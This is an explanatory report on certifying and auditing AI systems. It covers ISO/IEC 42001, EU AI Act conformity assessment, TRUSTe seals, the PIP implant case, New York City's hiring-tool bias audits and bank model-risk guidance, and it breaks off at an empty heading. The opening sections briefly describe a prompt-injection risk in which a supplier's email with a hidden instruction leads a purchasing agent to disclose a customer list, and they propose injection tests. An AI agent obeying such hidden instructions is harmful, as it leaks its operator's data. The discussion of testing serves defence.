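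### A management certificate and one agent

Suppose the wholesaler that runs C, the purchasing agent, earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifying body has seen a risk assessment for C, the name of its owner, an incident plan and the minutes of a yearly management review. The certifier could check all of these without sending C an email, so a supplier's email with a hidden instruction could still make C disclose the customer list. The wholesaler's own procedure may require tests before launch, but testing C on ten harmless quotations might be enough to meet that requirement.

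The certifier may not have examined C. If the wholesaler also runs a sales forecast and a chatbot, the certifier may have sampled records only from those. A certificate held by the developer of C's underlying model is even less informative about C, because the wholesaler chose C's tools, login and payment limits.

The wholesaler's certificate still has some value. A company where nobody could say who was responsible for C would probably not get one.

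### Certifying an agent that keeps changing

A certificate for C itself would be more useful, but it would be hard to keep valid. Suppose a certifier tests C in March. In May the developer replaces the underlying model with a newer version. In June a clerk adds "always answer suppliers' requests promptly" to C's standing instructions, which could make C more likely to obey a hidden request. In December the finance department raises the payment limit from €2,000 to €10,000. By then C is a different agent from the one the certifier tested, although its certificate looks the same.

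Certifiers usually deal with change in three ways, each with a weakness when the product is an agent.

| Method | How it works | Weakness for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance audits | The certifier returns at intervals, typically once a year for a management system | A change made the day after a visit can go unexamined for a year |
| Triggers | Certain changes require a new assessment | The holder has to notice the change and report it |
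| Expiry | The certificate lapses after a set period, typically three years for a management system | Three years is far too long for an agent whose model may change several times a year |

The triggers for a new assessment are the hardest to define. If every edit to C's instructions required a full assessment, the wholesaler would either stop improving C or stop reporting changes. If only "major" changes counted, the wholesaler would decide which ones were major. One compromise is to rerun a fixed set of tests, such as 300 emails with hidden instructions, after any change to the model, instructions or permissions. A full assessment would follow if C failed a test or gained a new tool. The certificate should also list the model version, instructions, tools and limits that the certifier tested, so anyone can compare them with the current settings.

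The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed would cover only how independently an agent can work. EU law now mentions agents, but only in a list of the types of AI that outside bodies can apply to assess. The list, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies but contains no test for an agent to pass. The list wouldn't help with C anyway, because the Act doesn't require outside assessment of a purchasing agent.

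### The EU's risk tiers

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices, puts detailed requirements on high-risk systems, and sets transparency rules for some others, such as requiring labels on AI-generated images. Most other systems, including A and C, face few duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities.

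A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and biometrics. Annex I lists the product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts.

A developer, which the Act calls a "provider", can argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. It has to document that argument before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the vendor of B, the CV-ranking tool, could not use it.

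### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the relevant article, sets out who carries it out. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, as the amending regulation is known, replaced the third paragraph, on products. With that change, a provider should work through these steps:

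1. If a product law in Section A of Annex I covers the system, follow that law's procedure, with the AI requirements added to it.
2. If the system is for any use on the Annex III list other than biometrics, carry out the assessment yourself. No outside body takes part.
3. If the system is biometric and you have fully applied EU harmonised standards or the Commission's "common specifications", choose between assessing it yourself and going to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such work.
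4. If the system is biometric and you have applied them only in part, or they do not exist, go to a notified body.
5. Repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| B, or another hiring tool | Its provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Its provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Facial recognition that identifies people at a distance | Its provider or a notified body if the standards are fully applied, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
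| The same system, for police use | The same, but a public authority acts as the notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a medical device | Whoever medical device law requires | 2 August 2028 |

For hiring and credit, self-assessment means the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documents against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match those documents. It then signs a declaration. This is not certification in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, so an employer that sees the EU's CE mark on B should not assume that an outsider has examined it. The assessment also does not cover the employer's own cut-off.

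Article 43 lets the Commission move hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses from self-assessment to the notified-body route without a new act of Parliament. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The biometric rules cover remote identification, emotion recognition and systems that sort people into categories by their bodies or faces, but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. If a standard comes with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part.

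Providers can normally choose any notified body. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, takes the notified body's place. For EU institutions, this is the European Data Protection Supervisor. For police systems, it is the national data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions. The rule prevents a vendor from choosing a lenient assessor, but the authority may later have to investigate a system it approved. The rule applies only when a notified body would otherwise do the assessment, so a vendor that has fully applied the standards can still assess its own police facial recognition system.

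The Omnibus created another exception by making the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms. The Commission passes the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly but no longer picks it, which removes one of the two conflicts of interest that Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

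The Omnibus clarified that adding AI to a product does not in itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If a product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they may still do so, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's main procedure and left it to machinery law.

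A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new scoring model for B could qualify. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. This exemption makes sense for small updates, but a provider could describe the planned changes so broadly that almost nothing would require a new assessment.

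### Later dates and late standards

The European Parliament adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, shortly before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses had been due to begin on 2 August. National Law Review warns companies against treating the change as a broad pause in European AI regulation, since other parts of the Act already apply. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

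Lawmakers postponed the dates because the standards, the appointment of national authorities and the national frameworks for conformity assessment were delayed, according to the preamble to the Omnibus. Because assessors are scarce, bodies that are already notified under product laws and meet certain conditions can assess the AI in those products, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

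On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how standards organisations develop the EU's AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If neither standards nor common specifications are available by December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. Vendors of hiring systems will still assess themselves in that case, but with no agreed standard for how much bias testing is enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not fill this gap, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets harmonised standards or common specifications, and ISO/IEC 42001 is neither. European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal.

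Many systems will never undergo a conformity assessment. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. If B's vendor sells its first copy in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can keep selling B to private employers without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rule spares companies from reworking old products, but it also gives vendors a reason not to redesign a system when they discover a flaw.

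### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites in the early 2000s. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe-certified sites with uncertified ones among roughly half a million popular sites. The data came from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software entered a new email address into each site's forms, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware.

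Of 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and an email address entered there received 485 messages a week.

The seal did not make these sites worse. Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that an easily obtained seal attracts the companies that most need to look trustworthy. TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites reported about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. Of 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003, it concluded that none required a site to change anything. Quality also appears to have declined. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, against 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (This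 count includes less popular sites, and Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.)

A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, had only 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. This suggests closer checks help, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and its advantage disappeared among sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

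TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The comparison is limited because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and because SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, such as the volume of email. A site could therefore meet TRUSTe's criteria and fail SiteAdvisor's tests. This difference also misleads people, because few visitors would guess that a "trust" seal permits 485 emails a week.

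TRUSTe's later conduct is harder to defend. Surveillance audits offer protection only if the certifier carries them out, and the FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and its chief executive described the problems as isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

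### Breast implants with a certified quality system

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system.

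TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. PIP gave its auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and hid all evidence of the unapproved one. The French criminal courts found that TÜV was itself a victim of PIP's fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud from delivery notes and invoices. In her case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty under the rules then in force to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. It did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

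A French appeal court later ruled that there had been such evidence. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court found TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. The court admitted claims from 13,456 women but rejected 6,205 others because their papers did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

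Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that France's top court had confirmed that TÜV failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. TÜV instead stresses that in May 2023 the court overturned each lower judgment in whole or in part and sent the case to another appeal court in Lyon.

PIP's certificate covered a quality system, but patients cared about the contents of the implants. A certifier that reads only the documents the wholesaler provides about C could miss a problem in the same way. A simple cross-check might reveal it, such as comparing the payments in C's log with the wholesaler's bank statements, which come from the bank. For B, the certifier could compare the number of applications in the test file with the number the employer received.

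### Questions to ask of any certificate

A buyer should ask for the certificate itself, because a logo on a website may remain there after the certificate has lapsed.

| Ask about | Question | A bad answer, for B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Did the issuer examine a management system, a product or a person, and against which standard? | "Our company is ISO certified," when the buyer asked whether B treats women fairly |
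| Version | Which model, instructions, tools and limits did the issuer test? | "The purchasing agent", with no version number |
| Date | When were the tests, when is the next check, and did the last one take place? | A three-year certificate with no record of a yearly visit |
| Issuer | Who issued it, who checks the issuer's competence, and is it independent of the vendor? | The vendor's own declaration, or a seal whose issuer has never refused or withdrawn one |
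| Exclusions | Which sites, products, uses or requirements did the issuer leave out? | Tests of C that left out emails from outsiders |

For ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor should also have a "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's controls and gives a reason for each one the vendor left out. The buyer can ask for a copy and contact the issuer to confirm that the certificate is still valid.

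## Bias audits of hiring tools

An employer in New York City can use B, the CV-ranking tool, only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. A certificate from the vendor is not enough. Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to enforce on 5 July 2023, sets this requirement for certain automated hiring tools. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, it was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

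### Which tools count

*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defines which tools the law covers. A tool is covered if it uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, tag, recommendation or ranking, and if this output substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The output meets this second condition only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

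Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool. Suppose one employer gives B's score 40% of the weight and experience and education 30% each, while another gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. Only the first needs an audit, even though the software is identical. An employer whose recruiters "treat the scores as advice" might also consider itself exempt, even if they never open a CV that scored below the cut-off. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and nobody checks that decision in advance.

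DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, explains that the law usually applies only to jobs based at, or associated with, an office in the city. It covers early screening as well as the final decision. It does not cover searching a bank of CVs or inviting people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Tools used to decide who hears about a vacancy are therefore outside the law.

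### Who may audit, and with what data

The auditor must be able to judge impartially and must never have helped use, develop or distribute the tool. The auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer must ensure that an audit takes place, but the vendor may commission it. Either way, a company with an interest in the result can choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did when their auditors filed false pollution readings.

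Auditors normally have to use historical data, the records of how the tool treated real applicants. They may use test data instead if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP leaves it to the auditor to interpret that term. DCWP sets no requirements for test data, except that the published summary must explain where it came from. Auditors may not guess applicants' sex or race, for example from their names.

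Several employers can pool their records and share one audit. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on the shared audit only if it contributed its own data, but there is no minimum contribution, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. A shared audit can therefore hide a disparity at a single employer. Suppose a vendor's pool contains 5,000 men, of whom 50% advanced, and 5,000 women, of whom 49% advanced. One employer in the pool contributed 50 men and 50 women, and advanced 30 of the men but only 15 of the women. That employer can still publish the result for the whole pool.

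### The impact ratio

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is:

0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. This is only a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone neither proves discrimination nor rules it out.

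The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women or Asian men. The example in DCWP's rule has 23 ratios, some of them based on very few people. Of 17 Native American women, 7 advanced, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and one more would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's numbers and justify the omission. This avoids some meaningless results, but the smallest groups may never get a ratio.

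### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much difference these missing people could make. They supposed that everyone of unknown sex belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them. The group's selection rate must then lie between these bounds:

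selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose that 20 more people applied for the job above without stating their sex.

| Assumption about the 20 | Women who advanced | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, and none advanced | 40 of 120 | 33% | 0.67 |
| All women, and all advanced | 60 of 120 | 50% | 1.00 |

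The published ratio of 0.8 could therefore reflect a serious disparity or none. The range is much wider for small groups. The example in DCWP's rule mentions 250 people of unknown sex or race. If race was unknown for all of them, the ratio for the 41 Native American applicants, which the rule gives as 0.85, could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

The employer knows whether the 20 people advanced, and Gerchick and colleagues want audits to include this information, but it is of limited help. Suppose 8 of the 20 advanced. If all 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.8. But if the 8 who advanced were men and the other 12 were women, it would still fall to 0.67. An auditor can narrow the range only with some evidence about who declines to answer.

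### Scores and the median

Some tools only give scores, and each employer chooses its own cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

This measure can miss differences away from the median. Suppose B scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only applicants who score at least 0.7, and 20 men and 8 women do. At that cut-off, the ratio is 0.4. A gap at the median can also disappear among the top scorers.

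Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. B scores applicants and recommends whom to interview, so both calculations arguably apply to it. A vendor that pools scores from employers with different cut-offs may have only the data for the median calculation.

### Publication and penalties, but no pass mark

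Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates, the ratios and the number of people left out. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but DCWP's rule does not require the employer to offer one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out".

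No audit result counts as a failure under Local Law 144. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action if an audit seems to show a disparate impact. In the agency's example of a scoring tool, the lowest ratio is 0.33, for a group of 12 Asian women, and an employer that published that result could keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, enforces the local one. Lam and colleagues define an audit as requiring the auditor to reach a determination, so by their definition a Local Law 144 "audit" is closer to a published test.

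Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advert. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a low published ratio might help someone bring one. No federal agency protects employers from liability for what they reveal in a local audit. An employer that suspects its tool is biased may therefore decide that risking a fine is safer than publishing an audit.

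### How few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about the use of a tool from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have withheld a bad audit result. The study calls this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that published audits but cannot tell which of the others were required to. The published results may also be better than is typical, because employers with poor ratios have the most reason to decide that they are exempt.

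Later searches found more reports, but still few. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had a published audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used software to track applicants, although not all such software would fall under the law.

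### What the audits contained

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined. That seems to contradict the earlier study, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios and each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one would do so is:

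1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

This comparison is only rough, because real ratios are not independent of one another, but it shows that neither number means much alone, since "over half of audits show adverse impact" and "almost all ratios pass" could both describe the same tools. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

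Missing data makes the results still harder to interpret. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, unknown applicants far outnumbered known ones. Using the bounds described above, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a large share, but it measures how uncertain the audits are, not how many tools discriminate.

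Test data appeared in 16% of the audit reports, and some of it was worthless. One audit used a random-number function to make up applicants' scores. Random scores will usually give every group a similar rate, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Even when reports used real data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that published the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that appeared to contain some of the same results. The law allows employers to pool their data, which could explain the overlap, but the reports did not make this clear. The law also requires the date when the employer started using the tool, but 86% of audits omitted it. Auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison, so 54% of audits had a ratio above 1, which is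 impossible under the legal definition.

Some companies nevertheless made strong claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

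Two of the paper's six authors, including Gerchick, work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger auditing. The team published its data and code, so others can check the counts. It also made ten recommendations for future laws, each in response to a problem it encountered.

| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Audits were scattered across employers' websites | A public register run by the enforcing agency, and a standard web address on each employer's site |
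| New audits replaced old ones at the same address | Employers keep every past audit online |
| Reports came in many formats, often without dates or versions | One machine-readable format that includes both and works with assistive technology |
| Audits covered only sex and race | Add other protected groups, such as disability, pregnancy and age |
| Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed | Deeper access to the system, where feasible |
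| Sex or race was often unknown | Publish results for these applicants, with bounds on every ratio |
| Pooled data and the median hid what happened at each employer | Explain where the data came from, and use measures that reflect real cut-offs |
| Auditors made up their own verdicts | Published guidelines for reaching a conclusion |
| Readers could not tell who would act on a finding | Describe who reviewed the results and how the employer makes decisions about bias |
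| Results required no action, and nobody seemed to enforce the law | Registration before use, clear penalties and active monitoring |

Gerchick and colleagues admit that the ten recommendations would probably not be enough, partly because an audit of one tool leaves out the recruiters and other software around it. But an employer could follow several of them without a new law. An employer using B could ask the auditor to calculate a ratio for the employer's own applicants at its cut-off of 0.7, and publish this beside the result for the vendor's pool. It could also name the version of B and give the range of ratios possible given the missing data. However, the employer would be volunteering evidence that its competitors keep private.

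### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

DCWP had little capacity to enforce a technical law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap. She said it had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

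In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, New York's State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement ineffective. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample and conducted the HireVue audits with repeated results, so they have an interest in how the city judges such reports.

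Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, but the comparison suggests that DCWP's reviewers were missing problems. DLA Piper gives a likely reason: the reviewers had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had already identified the 32 companies as publishing audits, so the comparison excluded employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

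The low number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Even with a perfect hotline, rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved, let alone how much weight its score carried.

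DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track annual audits, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. *Null Compliance* had argued that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely pursued it.

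### What the city changed in 2026

The agency has changed more than the audit has. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the agency's budget and staff in his first ten months, and it gained a Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The agency's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

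These changes address the lack of staff and expertise but do not change the calculation. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's page on the law, still links to the 2023 rule and states that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could lead to amendments.

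In September the council's speaker also proposed bills that would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). Unlike Local Law 144, the bills would require a system to pass, and they would apply to products, not just to employers' use of them.

### Rules without an outside audit

Other places regulate hiring tools without requiring an independent auditor. In the EU, providers will assess their own hiring systems. California and Illinois rely on discrimination law.

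California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, adopted regulations on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. The regulations don't require employers to test their tools for bias, but if an applicant sues, evidence of bias testing, or of its absence, is relevant to the claim and to the employer's defence. A court can consider the testing's quality, recency and scope, its results, and how the employer responded to them. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

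An employer using B in California would therefore gain little from an audit based on random scores, because the other side's expert could challenge it. Finding a gap between men and women and doing nothing about it could even harm the employer, whereas in New York the employer has met its duty under Local Law 144 once it publishes the gap. The weakness of California's approach is that applicants may never see a test unless somebody sues, and nobody is likely to sue without some reason to suspect discrimination. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) suggests that closer official attention may partly make up for this.

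An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for such decisions. The amendment requires neither an audit nor published figures. A careful employer would still have to test B to know whether it was complying, but could choose its own method.

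| | New York City | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| What applicants can see | Audit summary and notice | Usually nothing about testing | Notice that the employer uses AI |
| Groups covered | Sex, race and ethnicity | All groups that state employment law protects | All groups that the Human Rights Act protects |
| A bad test result | Local Law 144 requires no action | Can count against the employer in court, as can its response | May reveal a violation that the employer has to end |

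The approaches could work well together. New York's audit results are public but carry no consequences, while the two states impose consequences for discrimination but leave outsiders to find it. A law that combined them would have to address employers' fear that their own audits will be used as evidence against them. California's approach partly addresses this, since a thorough test followed by a real repair can help the employer's case.

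### Lawsuits over hiring tools

Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors, although they know most about how a tool works and supply it to many employers. The most important test of whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that used its screening software. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and been rejected every time.

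Workday argued that it only sold software and did not make hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed the case to continue on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that discrimination law can cover a vendor if employers hand over the traditional task of rejecting candidates to its software. She distinguished this from a spreadsheet or an email program, which employers might use while hiring but which does not take part in the decision. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

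The agency theory, like coverage under Local Law 144, depends on how much of the decision employers delegate. A vendor is more exposed to liability if its tool rejects applicants automatically than if a recruiter considers the tool's scores alongside other information. For B, the vendor's risk could depend partly on whether its customers ever open the CVs below the cut-off, so the vendor has a reason to require this in its contracts.

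In an earlier, simpler case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, settled an age discrimination claim in 2023 over software that *Null Compliance* describes as automatically screening out all older applicants. Such a rule is easy to recognise from the software's settings. Showing that a statistical model puts older people at a disadvantage is harder, because it requires data on whom the model rejected. An audit under Local Law 144 would not supply that data, because it includes no ratio for age.

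## Checks on credit models

US bank regulators were giving advice on credit-scoring models by 1997, more than twenty years before New York City passed its hiring law. Yet lenders rarely publish anything like the audit summaries that employers in the city post. A bank's own staff check its credit models, and government examiners can review their work. In the EU, too, providers of credit-scoring systems will assess their own products.

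Internal checks suit risks that the bank itself bears. If a model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank loses money, so the bank and its regulator both want accurate predictions. Neither has as strong a reason to look for creditworthy applicants whom the model rejects, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid.

### The guidance for banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on "model risk", usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. A third bank regulator, the FDIC, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

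Under SR 26-2, a well-run bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. It normally validates each model before first use. Reviewers examine the design, data and assumptions, and compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. They need enough independence to challenge the developers and enough standing to get the model changed. After launch, the bank continues to monitor the results. If a model predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default and 7% do, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Internal audit, the third of the three lines, checks whether this process works but generally doesn't repeat it.

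"Independent" validation therefore means independence from the model's developers, not from the bank. A bank can hire outsiders to validate a model, including one whose vendor won't reveal the code, but they work for the bank and have no duty to publish their findings.

The new guidance is looser than what banks were used to. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, describes it as more principles-based. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would not cover an agent that reads an applicant's bank statements and refuses the loan. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for these systems. The regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use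 them, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The most important limit for applicants is the definition of model risk, which covers adverse financial consequences. A model could predict defaults well, reject far more Black applicants than white ones, and still pass validation. The OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring had warned that a lender might be breaking the law if it could replace a variable with a comparably predictive one and get a less discriminatory result, as Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) recounts. The OCC withdrew the 1997 guidance on the day it issued the new guidance.

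### Lenders that are not banks

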